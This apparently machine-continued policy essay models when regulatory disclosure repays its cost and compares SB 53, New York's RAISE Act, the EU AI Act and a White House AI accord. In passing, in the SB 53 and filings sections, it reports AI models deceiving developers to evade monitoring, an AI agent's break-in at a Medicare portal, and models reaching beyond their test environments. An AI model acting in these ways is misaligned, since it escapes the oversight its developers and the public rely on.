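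Suppose two firms have similar costs 80 percent of the time, the bonus is $4 million and the penalty is $16 million. A firm that truly has high costs breaks even on average. A low-cost firm that claims to have high costs will probably be contradicted by its rival, so it expects to lose $12 million. That loss cancels out what it would save by avoiding a $4 million-a-year safeguard for three years. The regulator needs to apply this test only once, because it then knows both firms' costs.

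The required bonus and penalty rise quickly if the firms have less in common. If their costs matched only 60 percent of the time, the bonus would have to be $24 million and the penalty $36 million to have the same effect. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche think that large companies with many shareholders can bear such risks, but a startup might not survive the penalty. Even in the first case, an honest high-cost firm has a 20 percent chance of a $16 million penalty, which would be hard to defend in court. If firms expect the regulator to take away everything they gain from lower costs, they also have less reason to invest in cutting costs.

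### How to tell whether a system still works

A legislature or audit office overseeing the regulator can't learn much from the number of reports, because firms may file on time for years without disclosing anything informative. It can start by checking whether the reports differ enough for staff to match them to firms with the names removed. If they don't, the regulator can hardly use them to fit a rule to each firm. The measures of boilerplate and stickiness allow a rough version of this check on thousands of documents. But firms can vary their wording without adding information, so the differences between reports should also correspond to something an inspector can verify.

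The overseer can then ask which decisions the reports have changed. The regulator should be able to name recent reports that led it to loosen or tighten a limit, order a test or send an inspector. It should at least have asked for the calculations behind any unexpected figure, which EPA apparently did not do with Boeing. If all ten firms in the example still had the same limit after several years of reporting, the public would be paying for a disclosure system that produced the same results as a single ceiling.

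Perhaps the most telling sign is how many of the incidents that eventually became public were reported to the regulator by the firm before journalists, victims or researchers found them. An overseer can count these, and should also check how long the firm took to report each one after learning of it. In the Medicare portal breach, OpenAI told the Australian government before any outsider discovered the intrusion, but 29 days after its own security team recorded it. A year with no bad news is harder to interpret, because the products may have become safer or the firms may have stopped looking. The overseer then needs evidence from outside the firms, such as air monitors near a plant or independent tests of a product.

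## Working out when the fixed cost is repaid

A disclosure system is worth building if its later savings exceed what it cost to set up. The net gain in any year is

reports × (share recovered × uniformity loss − per-report cost).

The share recovered is the fraction of the uniformity loss that better-fitting limits eliminate. Disclosure beats the best single ceiling if its fixed cost is less than the discounted sum of its yearly gains. Both kinds of cost include only what disclosure adds to the cost of a single ceiling.

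The invented costs used so far are $150 million to set up, $8 million for each firm's first report and $4 million for each later one. With these costs and one release per firm each year, perfectly fitted limits would repay the fixed cost in year two. If the limits recovered only half of the $20 million loss, repayment would take until year four.

In that version the cost per report falls once and then stays the same. Now suppose the ten firms face a different system, which costs only $60 million to set up but needs more work on each report. A report costs $12 million in the first year, and this cost falls by 30 percent each year. The limits again recover half of the loss, so each report is worth $10 million.

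| Year | Cost per report ($ million) | Net gain from ten reports ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | –20.0 | –80.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 16.0 | –64.0 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 41.2 | –22.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 58.8 | 36.0 |

The system repays its fixed cost in year four. The table leaves out discounting, which matters little over so short a period. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, one of the two rates in the US government's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, the surplus after four years is about $14 million instead of $36 million. The White House budget office replaced that guidance in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

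### Changing one thing at a time

If the cost stays at $12 million, every report loses $2 million and the system never repays its fixed cost. Having more firms would increase the loss. The evidence from environmental reporting supports a one-time drop after the first year much better than a continuing decline, so the 30 percent figure is optimistic. If the cost fell by 30 percent once and then stayed at $8.4 million, the system would only just break even at the end of year six.

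With three firms instead of ten, the system repays the same fixed cost in year six. With 20 reports a year, it does so in year three, although the first year looks worse because the regulator must review twice as many expensive early reports.

The result is most likely to change if the reports become less informative, which may happen once firms learn what satisfies the regulator. For example, the share recovered could fall from 50 percent to 20 percent over four years.

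| Year | Share recovered | Value of a report ($ million) | Net gain from ten reports ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | –20.0 | –80.0 |
| 2 | 40% | 8 | –4.0 | –84.0 |
| 3 | 30% | 6 | 1.2 | –82.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 4 | –1.2 | –84.0 |

After four years the regulator has recovered none of the fixed cost. Making reports routine can justify that cost only if the cost of a report falls faster than the value of its information. Here the cost of a report falls by $7.9 million and the value by $6 million, but the difference only cancels the $2 million that each report lost at the start. The system would repay the fixed cost in year eight if the share then stayed at 20 percent while the cost of a report kept falling, but it would never do so if the share kept dropping to zero.

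A small decline in accuracy is enough to do this. Suppose firms report honestly but the reports are imperfect, so that the regulator classifies a share q of each type correctly. If it knows q and sets the two limits accordingly, it recovers

(2q − 1)²

of the uniformity loss. Classifying 85 percent of firms correctly recovers about half of the loss, and classifying 72 percent correctly recovers about a fifth. At 60 percent, which is still better than guessing, the reports recover only 4 percent, or $0.8 million per release.

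### Learning before an irreversible harm

The formula includes only the benefit of matching limits more closely to firms. Reports can also show that a technology is dangerous before it does irreversible damage.

Suppose a technology would bring $20 million a year for ten years but has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $1 billion of irreversible harm. Releasing it immediately is worth $100 million on average. If a year of reports would show for certain whether the harm will happen, the regulator could wait a year and allow release only if the technology is safe. That is worth $162 million on average, so the reports add $62 million even though immediate release already looked worthwhile. If the reports caught only half of the dangerous cases, waiting would still be worth $121 million.

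This is the *option value* of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. ICLE, a law-and-economics research center, uses the same idea to argue against early AI rules, because a regulator that waits can respond to observed problems instead of speculation. Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only over which mistake is harder to undo. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same conflict in climate policy. Waiting to cut emissions can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point.

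A regulator can limit how fast a technology scales up instead of allowing full release or stopping it completely. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier work on quotas to a developer who learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on how far the technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as its own information changes. Going slowly now preserves the option of stopping later. If the technology can take only a limited number of levels, this adjustable cap is also the only robust policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. Reports that inform the regulator sooner would let it raise or lower the cap sooner.

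Sometimes the missing fact is about the whole industry. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that promises to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

In Gan's scenario, the research needed to meet the cap would take at least 17 months even if the developer devoted all its computing power to it, and only 30 months are available. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. If it can rely only on a figure somewhat above that minimum, it can keep them with a policy that gives up 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If it could rely on the assumed figure, it could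 give up as little as 4.1 percent with a policy of the kind Gan studies. Better evidence about research productivity could therefore be worth almost 9 percent of that value. The percentages are only illustrative because the scenario uses a forecasting group's judgments, but a calculation based on the uniformity loss would omit this benefit.

### Other benefits and costs the sum leaves out

Some disasters would be so large, and their probability is so uncertain, that no estimate of the average harm is credible. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a *break-even analysis* for benefits that are hard to value. The analyst works out the smallest benefit that would justify the rule, rather than estimating the benefit itself. In the agency's example, a rule to reduce water pollution costs $105 million a year, so officials have to ask whether cleaner rivers could reasonably be worth that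 much.

In the version where information decays, the system is $84 million short after four years. Its reports could cover that shortfall by helping to prevent a $10 billion accident, but they would have to reduce the chance of the accident by 0.84 percentage points over the four years. Whether that is plausible is debatable, and a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any system. The regulator should therefore also explain how a report would lead someone to prevent the accident, and whether a lower ceiling would prevent it more cheaply.

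Reports may also serve several purposes. If another law already requires half the work in each report, only the other half counts as a cost of disclosure. The first report then adds $6 million in costs instead of $12 million, and the system pays for itself in year two.

A fast-changing technology makes the fixed cost harder to repay. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that the providers it studied promise between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available AI model. In both cases where it could compare the promise with what happened, the provider gave less notice than its policy promised. Mistral gave three months' notice instead of six, and OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would withdraw a version of GPT-4.1 three months later. A detailed report on one model can therefore become obsolete well before a disclosure system has paid for itself.

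Firms and officials may also have to start learning again with each new generation of products. If that happened every two years and brought the cost back to $12 million, the ten-firm system would never break even, because it would lose $4 million in each two-year cycle. If it happened every three years, the system would break even in year six, or in year fifteen if each new generation also required spending another $30 million on the system itself.

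### Why the best policy can jump

The calculation so far treats the value of information as given, but the regulator's rule can change how much firms differ, and so how much there is to learn. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, models a regulator that chooses the rule and the information together.

Two groups of producers in the model can specialize in opposite directions. The regulator can see how far apart they are, but not which group chose which direction. Specialization exposes outside households to income risks they cannot insure against. The regulator can charge producers for the differences between them, which keeps the groups closer together. It can also pay to learn which group chose which direction, then direct a public service where it will do the most good.

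If the groups are almost alike, the regulator gains little by directing the service well, so the information is not worth buying. Without information, the regulator also has less reason to let the groups differ, so a strong charge is best. Good information makes larger differences useful, which in turn makes the information more valuable. A much simpler version with invented figures shows the effect.

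| Difference allowed | Value without information ($ million) | Value with information, before its cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | –3 | 9 |

If the information costs $9 million, the best policy is to allow a difference of 1 and not buy it. If it costs $7 million, it is best to buy it and allow a difference of 3, for a net value of $2 million. A difference of 2 is never best, so when the cost falls below $8 million, the best policy jumps from a strict rule without the information to a much looser rule with it.

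The jump arises partly because the regulator in this version has to buy all the information or none. Jaag proves that a jump can happen even if the regulator can buy any amount of precision at a smoothly rising cost. Small amounts of information are often worth very little. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) examines an argument by Radner and Stiglitz that the first small amount has no marginal value, so useful information must bring increasing returns over some range. There are exceptions, but returns do increase for the ten firms. Raising the share of firms classified correctly from 50 to 60 percent saves $0.8 million per release, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent saves $5.6 million.

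In Jaag's model, greater risk to households or more expensive information favors the strict rule, and greater benefits from directing the service favor the looser one. The regulator can also replace its own monitoring with an authenticated certificate or with producers' reports backed by random audits if either is cheap enough; otherwise, the jump remains.

The rule should be somewhat stricter when the regulator relies on audited reports than when a certificate reveals the same facts at a fixed price. A looser rule increases what a producer can gain by lying, so the regulator has to audit more often. With the $60 million penalty from the ten-firm example, doubling the gain from lying would raise the audit rate needed before deployment from 20 to 33 percent.

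The model depends on strong assumptions. The two groups are the same size, and the links between them are fixed. The regulator can commit to audits and collect fines, but it has no cheap records that would reveal who did what and can use only one source of information at a time. The exact comparison between sources also assumes that producers do not change their behavior in anticipation of the later service. Jaag uses no data and shows only that a jump can occur under some conditions, not how common it is. The hidden fact in the model is also which way a group has specialized, rather than how dangerous a firm is.

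Even so, the model gives regulators a reason to be careful with small steps, because an agency that tried each change separately could reject two changes that are worth making together. Under the strict rule in the simplified table, the value is $1 million. Loosening the rule to 3 without buying information reduces the value to –$3 million, and buying the information for $7 million without loosening the rule reduces it to –$2 million. Doing both raises it to $2 million.

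### Estimating the inputs

A regulator will not know any of these inputs exactly, but it can give each one a range and work out how the repayment date changes while the others keep their values from the first table. The ranges below are invented, and the more favorable figure comes first.

| Input | How to estimate it | Range | Year the system pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Suppliers' bids, staffing plans and firms' set-up budgets | $30 million to $120 million | 3 to 5 |
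| Reports per year | A survey of planned releases | 20 to 3 | 3 to 6 |
| Uniformity loss per release | Thorough tests of a random sample of products | $40 million to $7.2 million | 1 to 13 |
| Share of the loss recovered | Officials classify the same products from reports alone | 64% to 25% | 3 to 9 |
| First-year cost per report | Time records and invoices | $6 million to $18 million | 2 to 6 |
| Yearly fall in that cost | New and experienced filers compared in the same year | 50% to 10% | 3 to 7 |

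The uniformity loss has the largest effect. It is $40 million if riskier firms must never pass 4, and $7.2 million if only one firm in ten is safer. A regulator with little money for research should probably spend it on learning how much firms differ before designing any disclosure forms.

Ranges are particularly important for the per-report cost, because the people who estimate it usually have a stake in the answer. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report quarterly on advanced AI models and large computing clusters. It expected about 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, replied that this estimate was vastly too low. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still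 listed the rule as a proposal that November, so there were no actual compliance hours to check the estimate against.

Testing one input at a time can make the repayment date look more certain than it is. If the fixed cost is $80 million instead of $60 million, the system still repays it in year four. If the share recovered is 40 percent instead of 50, or the yearly fall in cost is 20 percent instead of 30, either change alone delays repayment to year five. If all three changes happen together, repayment takes until year seven. The regulator should also test a few combinations, especially of inputs likely to turn out worse than expected together. If the technology changes quickly, for example, costs may stay high and reports may be less informative.

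If one input remains unknown, the regulator can calculate what value it must reach for the system to repay its cost in a given time. With the other figures as in the first table, the system repays its cost within ten years if the reports recover at least 22 percent of the loss throughout, which means classifying about 74 percent of firms correctly. For the system to repay its cost within four years, the reports would have to recover 46 percent. Officials may find it easier to judge whether the reports can meet that standard than to predict exactly how good they will be.

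### A trial with a date for review

A trial can reduce the uncertainty before the regulator spends the full $60 million. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice, in which a business considering AI can pay an irreversible cost to deploy it now, pay a smaller amount for a pilot, or wait. The business can still deploy or abandon the technology later if it runs a pilot or waits, but only a pilot lets it learn how the technology works in its own organization.

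Suppose a regulator with a four-year horizon thinks its system is equally likely to gain $36 million, as in the first table, or to lose $84 million because its information decays. Building it immediately would lose an average of $24 million. If a trial could show which outcome to expect, the regulator would build only in the good case, for an average gain of $18 million before the cost of the trial. A trial costing $15 million would therefore be worthwhile, ignoring the delay.

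But this calculation assumes that the trial gives the right answer. A one-year trial would be too short, because the good and bad cases are identical in the first year. In the second year, officials would classify about 85 percent of firms correctly in the good case and 82 percent in the bad one, a difference too small to detect from ten or twenty reports. The regulator would have to watch for earlier signs of decay, such as firms copying text from their last report. If the trial gave the right answer only three-quarters of the time, it would be worth no more than $3 million.

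Most of the trial's benefit comes from avoiding the fixed cost in the bad case, so the regulator should not begin by building the whole system. It could use a temporary reporting format, borrowed experts and a few firms. It should choose the firms at random, since safer firms would be the most likely to volunteer. It should also loosen the limits for firms that prove they are safer. Otherwise the trial would leave out the looser rule that makes reporting valuable, and firms would gain little from a good report.

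*Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a decision made in stages is not automatically an option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to continue or stop, a limit on what it can lose, and a real decision to make later. For a regulator, this means legal authority to end the trial, a fixed budget, and a date by which a named official must decide.

A date alone may be too rigid. The US Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which ICLE recommends as a model for AI, barred the aviation regulator from setting passenger safety rules before a specified date unless a serious incident occurred. Meanwhile, operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and disclose their vehicles' safety records. The date was originally 2012, but Congress kept extending it, and ICLE gives it as 2023, so a deadline does not guarantee a decision. The passengers had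 also agreed to the risk, unlike outsiders harmed by a dangerous technology.

Changes in the technology can also trigger a review. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws this lesson from DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, which specifies which changes to a tool require a new qualification and makes the applicant prove that any other change does not matter. A disclosure rule could similarly require a review if firms began building products in a way the reporting format did not cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that any legal threshold for AI audits be open to change, and cites training compute as an early measure that went wrong.

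The law should also say what happens if nobody decides by the review date. A trial could end automatically, because little of its spending would be lost. A full system should probably continue by default, because restarting it could mean paying the fixed cost again.

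## Applying the comparison to current AI rules

Lawmakers writing AI rules have mostly combined thresholds with disclosure rather than choosing one. They use a threshold to decide which developers must disclose, then impose much the same requirements on all of those developers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all work this way, and none of them caps capability. Six American companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

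| Rule | Who has to act | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
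| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or that officials designate | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | None | None | First steps due by December 31, 2026 |

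### California's SB 53

Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer that uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the original run and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> afterward exceeds the threshold. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

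Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how they decide that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards they then apply and how they protect the model from theft. They have to review this framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they have to say why and keep the full version for five years.

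Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries give regulators some of the information they would otherwise lack about systems that never reach the market. All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office.

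The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The last kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

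The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal caused no known injury and involved no stolen model weights. SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report a similar break-in unless the agent had also deceived the company in the way the law describes.

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. A startup with little revenue and a model above the compute threshold has to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to report them.

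### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions and disclosures. The biggest difference is in incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report after "discovering" an incident, a term the law leaves undefined, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers. New York's 72-hour deadline starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to finish its own investigation before reporting, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

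New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the office that oversees them. A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share. The office can write detailed rules and can consider asking for more information, such as what a developer learned after an incident. SB 53 gives California's emergency office much less freedom to expand the information it collects.

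The New York office has had little time to prepare. It announced its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By late November it had opened a registration portal, and the state's Attorney General had announced a unit to enforce AI laws, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. A new center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will test advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

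### The European Union's AI Act

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the European rules. The EU presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

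The Act says little about how to do this, so a voluntary code of practice supplies the details. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also promise to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Developers that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

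The code's deadlines depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at the Medicare portal could well fall under the five-day limit.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a short agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its own models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives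 the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies set dates later, on December 3, when they agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they will put internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. So the auditors may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check against.

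The accord has no capability threshold, since it applies to whoever signed it. It also differs from the laws in who learns the results. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or the public what the auditors find.

### What developers have filed so far

The frameworks are the most visible result of the new laws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Without a numerical threshold, it is hard to show that a developer has broken its own rule.

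The laws did not cause all of this. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 contributed whatever they added because of it and the legal duty to follow what they wrote.

The confidential filings are harder to assess. By now, a large developer on the normal schedule would have had to send California three or four summaries of internal risk, or 15 to 20 across all developers if there are five such developers. The public cannot request these summaries because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must produce yearly reports on incidents, with companies' names removed, but these reports do not have to cover the summaries. According to Mondaq, in early 2026 the office had not yet released its official reporting system and had given developers only interim contact details.

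With so few developers and such a narrow definition, the first yearly report may contain no incidents, but that would be weak evidence of safety. Three of the accord's signatories have disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems or went beyond their test environments, including four cases at Anthropic. Few of these cases seem to meet California's definition, so outsiders may learn more from companies' voluntary disclosures than from the official count.

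In Europe, outsiders see even less of what developers file, because the detailed model reports go to the AI Office. The public again has to judge mainly from what companies choose to publish.

The first prominent dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The framework required special safeguards against models that deceive people or sabotage safety research, and the group said the model's high cybersecurity risk meant those safeguards applied. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but said its safety report for the model had clarified when the safeguards applied.

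The complaint shows that a published framework gives outsiders something specific to check. It also shows how much a developer can gain from vague language, especially if the developer can explain what the language meant in the report that announces the model. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its framework but does not require the framework to be precise.

Other laws may matter more than AI rules when something goes wrong. After a security breach at OpenAI, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, which exist whether or not a state regulates frontier AI.

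### Risk without cost

Under all four sets of rules, developers are asked about risk but not about what it would cost to make a model safer. A framework may list a developer's safeguards, but a regulator can't tell from it whether a stricter safeguard would cost $1 million or $1 billion.

A regulator needs both kinds of information to tailor a limit to each firm. Developers use many of the same kinds of tests and safeguards, so asking for their past spending would at least let the regulator make yardstick comparisons. Spending figures would also be easier to audit than most of the information now requested under the laws.

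### Who can check the answers

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it can comply by saying it used none.

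The law's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed them. An engineer on another team who notices a false statement has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York removed the whistleblower protections from its RAISE Act before finalizing it.

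SB 53 and the RAISE Act both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception protects honest mistakes. But low estimates of a catastrophe's probability are already nearly impossible to disprove, and the exception makes them even harder to punish.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires independent audits and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to CSIS, drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act included similar requirements, but legislators removed them, in New York's case after fierce opposition. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act let the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it does not have to rely only on evaluators that developers choose.

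The accord requires an outside auditor, but each company hires its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Gujarat's old system, in which plants also hired their own auditors, produced many false reports. Large AI companies get more public attention than textile plants, which may help, but nothing in the accord's four layers removes the auditors' conflict of interest.

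### Whether a false report pays

In the ten-firm example, a riskier firm gains $15 million by passing as a safer one. To cancel that gain under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to prove 15 separate violations, each at the maximum penalty of $1 million. Under the RAISE Act, six violations at the maximum penalty would be enough, because the penalty is up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue test, $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

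European fines could deter much more. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, which would outweigh a $15 million gain if the Commission caught more than one false report in 40. For a company with $500 million in turnover, the maximum is close to the gain itself, so the Commission would have to catch almost every false report. A larger company probably also gains more from a false report, so this comparison somewhat overstates how much the European fines would deter it.

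The accord has no penalty. A company that broke it might lose some goodwill in Washington, but nobody could sue to enforce it.

The American laws give developers less reason to lie than the firms in the example have, because admitting a high risk does not by itself stop a release or tighten a legal limit. A developer might still understate a risk to avoid bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter laws later, or to avoid an expensive safeguard that its own framework would require. But it could avoid the safeguard more cheaply and safely by writing a framework that requires little.

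### The charge that these laws yield only paperwork

The answer to this charge, which Fryer's proposal for a menu also relies on, depends largely on whether a report ever changes the rule a firm faces. Under SB 53 it doesn't, because developers may release their models whether they report a high risk or a low one, and the emergency office can't set a limit in either case. The office may pass incident reports to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government, any of which might act. New York's office can add to the reporting requirements, but the RAISE Act doesn't let it impose separate capability limits.

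The frameworks are a partial exception, because the two states require each developer to obey the rule it wrote for itself. A developer that promises strict safeguards takes on more legal risk than one that promises vague ones, and it gets no looser limit in return. Even a very safe developer therefore has little legal reason to choose strict terms, and its choice reveals little about how safe it is.

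European rules come closer to tailoring requirements to each firm. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. A signatory whose model resembles a safe one can skip the outside evaluation. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to add safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concerns, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. A report could lead to lighter or heavier requirements, but this depends on whether the Commission has the staff and the will to use these powers.

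Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a stronger version of the objection that disclosure rules only produce paperwork. It scores SB 53 against ten principles, finds only partial or vague agreement, and concludes that the law yields merely a disclosure of intent. But the law also requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, and the state can penalize them for breaking their frameworks. The analysis is right that disclosure without verification or expert institutions is a weak protection against catastrophe.

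Defenders see SB 53 mainly as a way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave society exposed. On this view, the reports are valuable because they inform the next law, even if they change nothing for the firms that file them. In the break-even test, the reports recover none of the uniformity loss for now, so what officials learn has to justify the system on its own.

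*Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18 California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers. But the year's publicized incidents could have prompted these recommendations even without the filings. The strictest restriction on particular models in 2026 also came from outside the disclosure laws. CSIS reports that on June 12 the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

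So far, the criticism that the two state laws are just paperwork is fair if their purpose is to give different firms different rules. It is too early to say whether the laws work for gathering evidence, because that depends on whether the filings change any official decisions.

### How a compute threshold drifts

Compute thresholds are practical because developers know before training roughly how much compute they will use. But the threshold stays fixed while the technology changes, so it covers some low-risk models and misses some risky ones.

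As developers spend more on training, ordinary models will pass California's threshold. Suppose a company well behind the leaders trains its models with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and triples that amount every year. It will pass the threshold in about a year and a half, though it may still be well behind. The law would then cover companies that legislators meant to spare.

Meanwhile, better methods let developers get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds every year (again an invented rate), a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two. After two years, a new model with that capability would fall outside the American laws and only just meet the European threshold. After three, it would fall outside both sets of rules unless officials designated it.

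The second error is worse if the law is meant to catch dangerous products. Suppose disclosure gives eight of the ten firms in the running example their best limits, but two riskier firms fall below the trigger and release at 8. The average loss is $16 million per release, compared with $20 million under the best single ceiling. Missing two firms removes most of the benefit of disclosure.

Sources disagree on how many current models meet the thresholds. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About 15 more fell between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, so the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> covered roughly six times as many models on that list as a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A Stanford commentary says that no model met the SB 53 threshold. However, The Paypers names Anthropic among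 the companies that must register in New York, although none of Epoch's three models is Anthropic's.

One reason for the confusion is that developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so Epoch has to estimate it. Training compute determines whether a model is covered by the American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but neither requires developers to publish it. New York's office could ask for the figure when companies register. This would help and take little extra work, since developers already have to calculate the figure to know whether the law applies.

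California's law allows for the possibility that its definitions may become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, but any change requires the Legislature to act. An earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to propose how to manage the risk if smaller developers became dangerous, also leaving the final decision to the Legislature. In Europe, the AI Office can designate a particular model without waiting for a new law.

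### Other ways to decide who must disclose

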